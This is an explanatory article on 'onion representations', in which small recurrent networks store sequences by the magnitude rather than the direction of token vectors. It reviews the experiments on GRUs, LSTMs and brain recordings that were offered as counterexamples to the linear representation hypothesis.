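# Onion representations: a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis

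## The linear representation hypothesis and how a sequence can be stored by magnitude

In an onion representation, a neural network stores a sequence of symbols as a sum of vectors, and the size of each symbol's vector, rather than its direction, marks the symbol's place in the sequence. The representation is named after an onion because the network retrieves the sequence in layers, outputting the symbol with the largest vector and then removing that vector to expose the next largest. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, after finding this code in small networks they had trained to repeat input sequences. They offered it as a counterexample to a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that neural networks encode features as directions in activation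 space.

### Features as directions

A neural network turns its input into internal lists of numbers called activation vectors. A vector of 64 numbers is a point in a 64-dimensional activation space, and the arrow from the origin to that point has a length and a direction. A linear subspace is a flat region of this space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Researchers can read or replace the part of a vector that lies in a subspace without changing the part at right angles to that subspace.

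According to the LRH, this is how networks arrange what they know. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea the form in which it became popular. Each feature, meaning roughly a property of the input, has its own direction W, and the activation vector is a weighted sum:

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The weight x₁ is how strongly the first feature is active. A linear code therefore already uses magnitude, but only to give the amount of the feature that the direction identifies. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were one direction and royalty another. The features can be complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activations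 has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues had three reasons to expect this. First, a neuron that compares its input with a template fires more strongly when the match is better, so the most obvious computations produce directions. Second, each layer begins with a linear function, so a neuron can pick up a linearly encoded feature from the previous layer in one step, where a nonlinear code would take several. Third, directions may help a network generalise to inputs far from its training examples. A linear code can also represent more features than the network has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have room for many directions that are almost at right angles, and a network can use them all with some interference between features, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. These are good reasons to expect linear codes to be common, but they don't show that networks use only linear codes.

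### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noticed that people were using the same slogan for two claims. The weak LRH holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions. The strong LRH holds that all of them are, "or the vast majority". Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, since finding more linear features is little evidence about what else is in the network. He also doubted that many researchers would defend the strong form if it were stated explicitly. But some research plans depend on it. For example, a plan to list all of a model's features as directions and check that each is safe makes little sense if some features aren't directions.

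The strong form is also the one that a single example can refute, because it covers all features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain that most of this literature relies on the weak form. That form is very hard to falsify, because its defender can reply that any nonlinear feature was never one of the "some" it covers. They list the onion result among the counterexamples to the strong form. Smith's wording is softer than theirs, and one feature in one small network is only weak evidence against a claim about "the vast majority" of features.

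People also disagree about what "linear" means. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate the claim that a network embeds features linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them out. Csordás and colleagues count a feature as linear if it has its own linear subspace, of any dimension, which is a fairly generous test.

### The repeat task and the gated recurrent unit

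The paper's test case is the repeat task, a very simple memory task. A network reads a random sequence of one to nine tokens, each one of thirty possible symbols, with repetition allowed. A special token then marks the end of the input, and the network has to output the same tokens in the same order. Memorizing the training sequences doesn't help, because there are only a million of them, out of about 20 trillion possible sequences of length nine, and none of the 5,000 test sequences are among them.

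The networks are recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and store everything they have read so far in one vector, the hidden state. Once the marker arrives, the network can no longer access the input and has to produce its output from that vector. In the output phase it decodes autoregressively, so each token it produces becomes its next input.

Csordás and colleagues used the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network whose gates decide how much of each new input enters the hidden state. They preferred it to the more common LSTM because an LSTM carries two state vectors and a GRU only one, which leaves a single place to look and to intervene. At each step t the GRU updates its hidden state h as follows:

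h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is the candidate, a proposed new state that the network computes from the current token and the old state. The gate z_t holds one number between 0 and 1 for every channel, that is, for every entry of the hidden state, and the symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. Where the gate is 1, the candidate replaces the old value. At 0 the channel is frozen, and at 0.1 the new value is nine parts old state and one part candidate. The network computes the gate afresh at every step, again from the current token and the old state, so it can learn to open and close different channels at different times. (A second gate, which matters less here, controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.)

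### Two ways to store a sequence

A GRU can use these gates to give each position its own subspace. With 64 channels, it could set aside seven for each of nine tokens. The first seven gates would be open for the first token and then close sharply, so later tokens wouldn't overwrite those channels. The subspaces needn't line up with individual channels. This is a linear code in the sense of the LRH, because one could change the third token by replacing only the contents of the third subspace.

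The alternative is to store every token in the same space at a different scale. All the gates close gradually and together, so each token is added at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose for simplicity that the candidate is the token's own vector. If the gate takes the values 1/2, 1/6 and 1/16 for three successive tokens, their weights in the final state are about 0.39, 0.16 and 0.06, each 0.4 times the one before. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and only its weight encodes its position.

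### Peeling the onion by hand

To show that a sequence can be recovered from such a sum, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model by hand. The model has a memory vector, which starts at zero, and a separate number that holds the current scale. The first token goes into memory at scale 1, and each later scale is 0.4 times the previous one, giving 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on. At the start of the output phase, the scale jumps to −1 and then shrinks by the same factor, so the rule that added the tokens now subtracts them. Training adjusts only the embeddings (the token vectors) and the output layer, which uses the memory to choose a token. They trained the model from five random starting points, and every run reached perfect validation accuracy.

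Take the sequence (a, b, a), and let **a** and **b** be vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The memory after reading is 1**a** + 0.4**b** + 0.16**a**, which comes to 1.16**a** + 0.4**b**. Decoding then runs like this:

| Step | Memory | Token read | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16**a** + 0.4**b** | a | 1**a** |
| 2 | 0.16**a** + 0.4**b** | b | 0.4**b** |
| 3 | 0.16**a** | a | 0.16**a** |

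The example also shows how the code is nonlinear. The first and third tokens lie along the same line, so projecting onto that line gives their sum, 1.16, but not the separate magnitudes 1 and 0.16. Replacing the component along that line would change both tokens. No other line or plane isolates the third token, because it has no direction of its own. A decoder can still recover it, but only by first identifying the tokens stored at larger magnitudes and subtracting them.

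The scheme uses a factor of 0.4 so that the current token has the largest weight. The worst case is a sequence in which every later token is the same, such as (a, b, b, b), because all the later weights then add up on one vector. With a factor of 0.4, their sum never exceeds two thirds of the current weight, however long the sequence, since 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … approaches 0.667. Any factor below 0.5 keeps the sum under the current weight. With a factor of 0.6, the decoder would wrongly start with b on (a, b, b, b), because the weight on **b** would be 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176, which is more than the 1 on **a**. This calculation assumes perpendicular token vectors, and the margin shrinks if they overlap.

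The decoder also needs each output token fed back as an input, because choosing a token does not change the memory. The toy model can subtract **a** only if a arrives as an input. Without that input, the memory would stay at 1.16**a** + 0.4**b** and the output layer would produce a every time. A more complex recurrent network could in principle identify and remove the dominant token within its own update, but it would have to repeat the output layer's computation internally. Autoregressive decoding avoids this repetition by feeding the chosen token back in. It also makes the scheme brittle, because one wrong output causes the model to subtract the wrong vector, which corrupts the memory used to decode all later tokens.

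Codes that use scale in this way were not a new idea in 2024. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues had described how a network might pack two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down, and Z is a whole number that sets how finely the code records x. With Z = 10, the numbers 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352, where the first digit holds a coarse version of x and the remaining digits hold y. They thought that networks were unlikely to use such schemes widely. Most of a network's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before it could do much with them. Rounding is discontinuous, so a network can only approximate it with steep slopes, which gradient descent may struggle to find. They also estimated that the scheme in this example would need about 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it began to beat a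 linear code.

The repeat task avoids most of this. The network only has to output the stored tokens one at a time, without computing anything from them. The discontinuous step of choosing one token out of thirty happens during decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token and feeds it back in, so the network doesn't have to approximate that step.

### Why a small network would use this code, and what limits it

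Csordás and colleagues explain the advantage of an onion code for a small network by the number of directions it needs. If every position has its own subspace, the network needs a direction for every pairing of token and position. They count 300 pairings, although thirty tokens times nine positions is 270. An onion code needs only thirty directions, one for each token. Thirty directions can all be at right angles to one another in 64 dimensions, or even in 48, the smallest size they trained, but 270 cannot.

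A shortage of dimensions doesn't rule out giving each feature its own direction, because superposition would let a network fit in more directions than it has dimensions. But superposition works best when few features are active at the same time, and a full-length sequence always activates nine of the 270. It seems reasonable to expect that a network short of dimensions would learn the onion code more easily, and the smallest GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained did learn it.

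An onion decoder has to remove four other tokens before it can read the fifth, whereas a code with one subspace per position would let a decoder read the fifth directly. Csordás and colleagues say that the onion code suits recall in forward or reverse order but cannot serve as a general store with arbitrary access. Reverse order is, if anything, simpler for a GRU. If the gate stays at 0.6 throughout, three tokens end up with weights of 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6, so the last token has the largest weight and is decoded first. Csordás and colleagues leave open whether a code with such restricted access is useful to models that do more complex, real-world tasks.

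Numerical precision sets the other limit. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token's weight is about 0.00066. A smaller factor would separate the layers more clearly but run out of precision sooner. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is roughly 1.008, so a channel that already held a 1 would lose the ninth token's contribution entirely. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that networks can use onion representations in bf16 without difficulty. They suspect that many redundant channels act as an ensemble, making up for the coarse rounding in each, but they did not establish how long a sequence the code can hold.

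## Experiments on recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence

A GRU's gates allow both kinds of storage, so finding out which one training produces takes experiments. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 channels on the million random sequences of the repeat task, with five training runs for each size. Each run took up to 40,000 steps of 256 sequences, or about ten passes through the data. They scored the networks by exact match, which counts a sequence as correct only if every token is right. The networks with 48 channels reached 95%, those with 64 reached 97%, and all the larger ones reached 100% after rounding.

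The final hidden state of even the smallest networks therefore contains nearly all the information needed to repeat the sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how that vector is organised. They first tested the one the LRH would suggest, that each token has a separate linear subspace.

### Swapping part of the hidden state

If the third token has its own subspace, copying the contents of that subspace from the network's state after one sequence into its state after another should change the output only in the third position. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. They edit the state for the base input, using contents from the state for the source input.

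Csordás and colleagues built each test pair by starting from the target output. Suppose the target is (b, d, a, c) and the test concerns positions 1 and 3. The base is then (x, d, y, c) and the source is (b, q, a, r), where x, y, q and r are random tokens. Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from source to base should make the network output the target. Each position had a 50% chance of being selected for copying, and a trial succeeded only if the whole output matched the target.

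The subspaces are hard to find because they may not line up with individual channels. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of them. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping in the source's first input should change the output to true. But swapping the first neuron only moves its value from −0.34 to 0.60, which isn't enough, and the output stays false. If we first undo the rotation, the first coordinate contains only the first input, and the swap works.

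Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation by gradient descent. At each training step it rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the rotation to bring the output after the swap as close as possible to the expected one.

In this original version, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made that number learnable too. Csordás and colleagues used a variant in which training assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. They wanted this because only the longest sequences have a ninth token, so a network might well give early positions more coordinates. The unassigned coordinates can hold other information, such as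 the length of the sequence.

The swaps succeeded in 91% of trials at size 512 and in all of them at size 1,024, so these networks seem to give each position its own subspace. The success rate was 18% at size 256, 1% at size 128, and zero at the two smallest sizes. In their introduction, Csordás and colleagues list size 128 among the networks with position-specific subspaces, but the 1% success rate doesn't support that.

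### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

The networks below size 512 also solve the task, so they must store the sequence in some other way. The second hypothesis was that they store overlapping pairs of tokens, each pair in its own subspace. For the sequence (a, b, c, d), the pairs would be (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d).

Pairs would suit a decoder that receives its own outputs. After producing b, it could find the pair that starts with b and output its second token. This rule fails on a sequence such as (a, b, a, c), where two pairs start with a. The networks handle repeated tokens, so they must have another mechanism, which Csordás and colleagues did not identify.

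Under this hypothesis, changing b means replacing two subspaces, using a source sequence in which the new token has the same neighbours as b. Csordás and colleagues changed only one token per trial, because swapping half the tokens would have replaced most of the state and made the test too easy. The single-token test was still more demanding, because it usually required several replacements to be correct at once.

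The table gives the success rates for both tests. The lower two rows are for control networks, which come up next.

| Subspace swap | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single tokens, control networks | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token pairs, control networks | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

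The perfect pair scores at sizes 512 and 1,024 add little, because a network with a subspace for every token would also pass the pair test. That test moves the same token's subspace along with some of its surroundings. The result at size 256 is more informative, since pair swaps work 97% of the time and single-token swaps 18%. The pair test is easier, which may explain some of this gap but probably not all of it. Pair swaps work in about half of the trials at size 128 and in almost none at sizes 48 and 64.

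### Could the search have missed the subspaces?

A low DAS score can mean that a network has no such subspaces, or that it has them and the search missed them. Wu and colleagues warn that when a search finds nothing, "it could easily be a failure of the alignment search algorithm". This is a serious worry because the argument for onion representations starts from two failed searches.

Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of GRUs as controls. In the output phase, these networks receive only a padding token, so they have to produce the whole sequence without receiving their earlier outputs as input. Networks of size 64 and above still solve the task perfectly. At size 48, average accuracy is 88%, with large differences between runs.

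DAS works well on most of these controls. Single-token swaps succeed every time from size 128 upwards, and pair swaps succeed 95% of the time at size 64. So the method can find linear subspaces in a 64-channel state when they exist, and its 1% success rate on the ordinary networks of that size is good evidence that those networks store the sequence differently. The control doesn't help at size 48, where DAS succeeds at most 18% of the time on networks that mostly solve the task, so the method may work badly at that size. Csordás and colleagues overlook this case when they write in an appendix that the pair swap succeeds "on all scales".

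A flexible search could also make the opposite error and find subspaces that a network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the success rate above chance in small networks. The rate did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search through. This warrants some caution about the perfect score at size 1,024, but the gates in that network, described below, are independent evidence of a separate compartment for each position.

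The controls also show that a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason the 64-channel network with feedback uses an onion code. A network of the same size without feedback stores the sequence in linear subspaces and scores 100%, slightly better than the onion network. Feedback must matter too, perhaps because it makes an onion code easy to decode and so easier for training to find. The shortage looks more important at size 48, where the networks with feedback reach 95% and those without it 88%. Csordás and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shortage.

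### Gates and the onion edit

Both linear hypotheses failed on the smallest networks, so Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates directly. In a network of size 1,024, the gates start open and then close sharply, with different channels closing at different times. The pattern is the same for every input. In a network of size 64, all the gates close gradually and together. This suggested the third hypothesis, that the small networks use an onion representation.

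Testing it required a different kind of edit, because an onion has no subspace to swap. To replace the token at position j, Csordás and colleagues add a scaled difference between two token vectors to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

Here x_old and x_new are vectors for the old and new tokens, and s_j is the scale for position j. The scale has an exponential part, a linear part and a constant. Each of g, γ, β and b contains one learned number per channel, so different channels can shrink at different rates. The token vectors are also learned from scratch, separately from the GRU's input embeddings. At size 64 there are 2,176 learned numbers, and the GRU stays frozen.

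The toy model from the previous section shows why such an edit should work on an onion representation. Its memory for (a, b, a) was 1.16**a** + 0.4**b**, with the third token scaled by 0.16. Adding 0.16(**b** − **a**) gives 1**a** + 0.56**b**, which is the memory for (a, b, b).

On the trained GRUs, the edit produced the intended sequence most of the time at every size:

| Onion edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
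|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Control networks | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At size 64, where neither subspace swap got above 1%, the onion edit reaches 87%. The network itself achieves 97% on the task, so the formula only approximates what the network does. Csordás and colleagues report averages over all positions, which don't show whether the failures are concentrated in the later, smaller layers.

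Fixing γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy to 21%. With those values the scale becomes g + b + j, which rises by one at each position in every channel. The drop shows that the edit depends on learning how the scale changes with position. It doesn't show that the change has to be exponential, because the paper doesn't report a version with a learned linear term and no exponential. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) later reused the edit on another type of recurrent network in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They point out that the linear term can grow with position, so the formula allows later tokens to have larger scales as well as smaller ones. For the small GRUs, the evidence that the scales shrink comes mainly from the gates.

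The onion edit also relies on information that a subspace swap doesn't need. Whoever applies it has to know which token is being replaced to subtract the right vector, whereas a swap overwrites the old contents without identifying them. The edit then adds a learned vector, while a swap copies the new contents from a state the network produced. Csordás and colleagues show that their edit is mathematically equivalent to an interchange intervention if one first decomposes the state into a list of token vectors. They acknowledge that these vectors get their meaning from outside the network.

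### Why the edit works on large networks too

The onion edit's scores of 95% and 94% at the largest sizes seem at first to be a problem, since DAS had already found a linear subspace for each position in those networks. If the edit works equally well on a network with a linear code, its success alone doesn't show which of the two codes a network uses.

Csordás and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the gates. In all the networks, gates start open and close in order as the sequence goes on. The edit can't reproduce an arbitrarily sharp closure, but it has a separate decay rate for each channel, and many channels with different rates can together approximate one closely enough. Separate compartments are in a sense an extreme case of the same formula, in which the scale for a position is large in that position's channels and close to zero in the rest.

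At size 64, the edit succeeds 41% of the time on the control networks and 87% on the ordinary networks, with the same number of learned values in both cases. At size 48, the figures are 24% and 83%. So the edit is not flexible enough to succeed on every network. But on controls of size 256 and above, it succeeds 92% to 98% of the time, even though those networks have a subspace for every position and receive no feedback that they could use to peel an onion. A successful onion edit is therefore weak evidence of an onion code in a large network.

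The evidence for an onion code is much stronger at size 64, because results other than the onion edit also support it. DAS fails on the ordinary networks and succeeds on the controls, the onion edit does the reverse, and the gates close in the way an onion code requires. Size 48 has the same pattern of edit scores but no convincing test of DAS. Size 128 is harder to classify, because the onion edit scores 89% and pair swaps score 54%. A mixture of the two codes would fit those scores, but so would a pair code that the onion edit happens to approximate.

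### Reading the sequence back out

Besides interventions, which test what a network uses, Csordás and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to predict the stored sequence from the final hidden state. A linear probe and an MLP (a small network with a hidden layer) predicted all the tokens at once. Two GRU probes predicted them one at a time, one with its outputs fed back as input and one without. They included the one with feedback, which has the same form as the original decoder, to check that decoding is easy to relearn.

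The last probe, designed for onion representations, decodes the final hidden state one token at a time. A two-layer classifier identifies each token, and the probe then subtracts it using learned vectors and scales. The classifier normalises its input so that it can recognise later tokens even though little of the vector is left by then. Csordás and colleagues say that the normalisation isn't strictly necessary but makes training much faster.

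| Probe, at size 64 | Ordinary networks | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Csordás and colleagues conclude from the ordinary networks' low scores that an onion representation is "impossible" to decode without autoregressive feedback, which is too strong as a general claim. The onion probe receives only the final hidden state, and it subtracts each of its own predictions from that state before making the next. The whole loop is therefore a fixed function from the state to the sequence, and a feed-forward network with enough layers could carry out the same rounds one after another. The experiment shows that the probes they trained without a peeling loop did not learn to do this, with the best reaching 25%. No theorem rules out a deeper or differently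 trained probe doing better.

The onion probe is also no better than the onion edit at identifying an onion code, since it scores 96% on controls that keep their pairs in linear subspaces. The linear probe separates the two kinds of network far more clearly, scoring 1% on networks with an onion code and 89% on the controls.

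## Tests in a word-repeating network, the human brain and language models

The original experiments used only GRUs, which learned random sequences. Csordás and colleagues suspected that other gated networks, such as the LSTM, would benefit from the same code. In October 2026 Momeni and colleagues tested an LSTM that repeats English words. The network stores later sounds at smaller scales, as an onion code requires, but it changes their direction, which a strict onion code doesn't allow.

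### A network that repeats English words

Dager and colleagues had trained the network for an earlier study. Its encoder reads a word one phoneme (speech sound) at a time, and its decoder then produces the same phonemes in order. Each has a single layer of size 128. They trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words, built from 42 phonemes, and it was the smallest network that repeated all these words perfectly. It also repeats 97% of pseudowords, made-up words that follow English sound patterns, so it hasn't just memorised the training words.

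Momeni and colleagues joined the LSTM's hidden state and cell state into one vector of 256 numbers. To measure what a phoneme contributes, they subtracted the vector before the phoneme from the vector after it. The cell state turned out to hold the code. Editing it alone worked about as well as editing both states, while editing the hidden state alone never worked.

These contributions were largest at the first position and shrank from there. In three untrained networks with random weights they stayed the same size, so the trained network learned to shrink them. But the direction of a given phoneme's contribution also changed with position. Directions were similar at neighbouring positions, and the similarity fell with distance until the contributions were almost at right angles. The change in direction might only reflect the surrounding phonemes, which differ from word to word, so Momeni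 and colleagues then used interventions.

### The spiral account

They proposed that the network marks position by a shrinking scale together with a rotation, and called this the spiral hypothesis. To test it they kept the onion edit but changed its formula for the scale at position p, which still multiplies the phoneme vectors channel by channel. The spiral version starts from a simpler scale:

s_p = gγ^p + b

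In every channel, g is positive and γ lies between 0 and 1, so each scale falls steadily towards a constant b. The edit then groups the 256 channels into 128 pairs, treats the two scales in each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle pω, which is proportional to position. Each pair has its own learned ω.

Momeni and colleagues' formula rotates the scales rather than the phoneme vector itself, though they describe it as turning the phoneme's direction. For example, rotating a pair of channel scales (1, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 1). Multiplying by these new scales turns the phoneme vector (1, 1) by 90 degrees, to (−1, 1), but turns (1, 0) by 180 degrees, to (−1, 0). The original onion edit already allowed some change of direction, because each channel could shrink at its own rate. The spiral also lets a channel's scale swing between positive and negative while it decays.

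Momeni and colleagues replaced one phoneme at a random position, for example turning "plant" into "plint", and counted the edit as a success only if the decoder produced the whole target correctly. They also ran the edit in the opposite direction and between pairs of real words. For comparison, they used DAS to swap subspaces covering one position or two neighbouring positions.

| Edit | One-position subspaces | Two-position subspaces | Onion | Spiral |
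|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to pseudoword | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| Pseudoword to real word | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| Real word to real word | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The spiral edit does best in every row, but by a large margin only when the target is a pseudoword. That margin comes mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the onion edit quickly gets worse. Because the scale keeps shrinking, it differs little between late positions, so a second signal is more useful there.

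The decoder's knowledge of English also affects these scores. When Momeni and colleagues excluded targets containing a three-phoneme sequence that never occurs in the training words, the spiral edit's success rate on pseudowords rose from 0.722 to 0.866. Some failures therefore seem to come from the decoder's difficulty with strange words rather than from a wrong account of the code. The same may be true of the subspace swaps, which failed completely on pseudowords but succeeded 57% of the time between real words. The evidence against position-specific subspaces is also weaker here than for the 64-channel GRUs, because there was no control network on which DAS was known to work. Still, the onion and spiral edits did far better on the same targets.

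### Does the rotation explain the improvement?

The spiral edit has fewer learned values in its scaling formula than the onion edit (896 versus 1,024), so a more flexible scaling formula does not explain its success. When Momeni and colleagues added rotation to the purely decaying scale, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the original onion scale lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. They conclude that rotation helps only when the scale decays steadily.

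The second result is odd, because the onion scale with rotation includes the spiral as a special case. Setting its linear term to zero and restricting g and γ gives the spiral formula, so it could in principle have scored 0.72 as well. Its lower score must come from how training went or from overfitting. The comparison rules out extra capacity as the explanation for the spiral's higher score, but it also shows that these scores depend on how easy an edit is to train. Changing the starting values of the phoneme vectors moved the spiral edit's score between 0.72 and 0.81.

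Better evidence for the rotation comes from edits in which Momeni and colleagues learned the scales for each position, with no formula connecting them. The best version reached 0.78, against 0.73 for the spiral in the same comparison, and the learned scales still rotated with position. They also tested an edit with a linear term and no exponential, which the GRU experiments had not included. It scored 0.658, against 0.650 for the full onion edit, so the success of an onion edit is very weak evidence that scales shrink exponentially.

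These results come from one trained network of one size. Larger GRUs used a different code from smaller ones, and Momeni and colleagues expect the spiral won't appear at every size either.

### Recordings from the auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in people. They used recordings from 20 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for clinical monitoring, as they listened to 152 short sentences. They analyzed the superior temporal gyrus, a part of the auditory cortex that responds to speech. Of the 108 electrodes there, 59 responded to the sentences, in nine of the patients. For each phoneme, they took the average activity between 70 and 150 Hz, which roughly tracks the firing of nearby neurons, and subtracted the average for the phoneme before it. They left out the first word of each sentence and the first phoneme of each word, which gave them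 1,110 response changes.

The changes became smaller later in the word, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.38 between size and position. This decline also appeared when the phonemes were divided into four groups by surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each phoneme is given the start of the word. The only exception was a rise at the fourth position in the most surprising group. Predictability could otherwise have explained the decline, because later phonemes are usually easier to guess and predictable sounds produce weaker responses. The direction of the changes also carried some information about the sound. Two consonants or two vowels produced changes in weakly similar directions, while a consonant and a vowel produced changes almost at right angles.

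This evidence is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence from the network. Momeni and colleagues edited the network's state and changed its output, whereas the brain data are only correlational. They acknowledge that the brain may not read position from this signal at all. The patients were only listening, so we don't know whether the activity stores the word for later recall, and neural fatigue over the course of a word would look much the same. The rotation has not been tested in the brain because that would require many repetitions of the same phonemes at several positions.

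### The primacy gradient

Psychologists already had a similar idea, the primacy gradient, about how people remember a list in order. All the items are active at once, the first most strongly and each later one a little less. Recall selects the most active item and then suppresses it, so that the next most active item can be selected. Hurlstone (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Memory for serial order across domains* and concluded that verbal memory uses a primacy gradient together with position marking, which ties each item to a separate signal for its place. *Toward Understanding the Brain Dynamics of Music* describes some support from animals. In recordings from macaques copying geometric shapes, activity for the coming movements showed such a gradient.

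Momeni and colleagues regard the onion code as a primacy gradient and the spiral's rotation as a form of position marking. They use this to explain why people recall the first items in a list best, get worse along the list, and improve slightly on the last item. *Serial Recall*, by Hurlstone, describes this as a standard finding for verbal, visual and spatial lists. Momeni and colleagues suggest that the first item resists interference because its scale is the largest. The last item has the smallest scale, but no later item interferes with it.

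The match isn't exact, as recall errors show. When people recall ABC and wrongly start with B, they are about twice as likely to say A next as C. A primacy gradient explains this, since A is still the most active item. The hand-built onion model would also produce a next. Its memory for (a, b, c) is 1**a** + 0.4**b** + 0.16**c**, and a wrong first output of b leaves 1**a** − 0.6**b** + 0.16**c**, in which **a** has the largest coefficient. But the model then subtracts only 0.4**a**, which leaves 0.6**a** as the largest term, so it produces a again. Suppression in the psychological models would prevent that repetition, although subtracting a fixed amount lets an onion code keep a second copy of a token that occurs twice.

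### Circles and spirals in language models

Language models also contain features that a single direction can't represent, but the known examples depart from the LRH in a different way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. They looked for features that no rotation can split into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward a few days.

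A circle needs two dimensions, so it contradicts the idea that every feature is one direction. But the circle lies in a plane, and one could replace Monday with Thursday by swapping the contents of that plane. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in this sense. An onion code doesn't allow such a swap for a single token.

The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists a spiral, found by Kantamneni and Tegmark in 2025, that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B use to represent numbers in two-digit addition. Each point on this spiral represents one number. The spiral in the LSTM is largely unrelated, because the LSTM adds several phonemes together in one vector and uses scale and rotation to keep their order.

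### Would larger models use an onion code?

Csordás and colleagues thought onion codes could also arise in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and in state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks. They tested neither, and no one seems to have published a test since. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists onion codes only for GRUs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mistakenly says that the original experiments included small language models.

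Csordás and colleagues base their case on the limited space in a large language model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. The model has to represent far more features than this vector has dimensions. This gives the model a reason to compress its features, but superposition is another way to do that, and it keeps them linear.

One argument for linear representations in Transformers is that attention copies information between positions through a linear map, and another linear map turns the final vector into scores for the next token. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature a linear map can decode must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. They also trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output layer instead of the usual linear one. In some runs the network reached about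 95% accuracy while a linear probe reached only about 20%. So a linear output layer seems to encourage linear codes. But the theorem only covers features that a linear map decodes. The GRUs could use an onion code with a linear output layer because that layer only had to decode the outermost token.

The other common argument is based on normalisation. Each part of a Transformer layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, rescaled to a standard length (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025). Braun suggests that this favours directions, because rescaling preserves them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to have nearly the same length. Experimental results mostly support the argument. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm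 Decomposition* (2026), probes given only the length of an activation performed near chance, and setting all activations to length one barely affected the performance of other probes. However, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) finds a separate role for length, since changing it impairs different abilities from changing direction.

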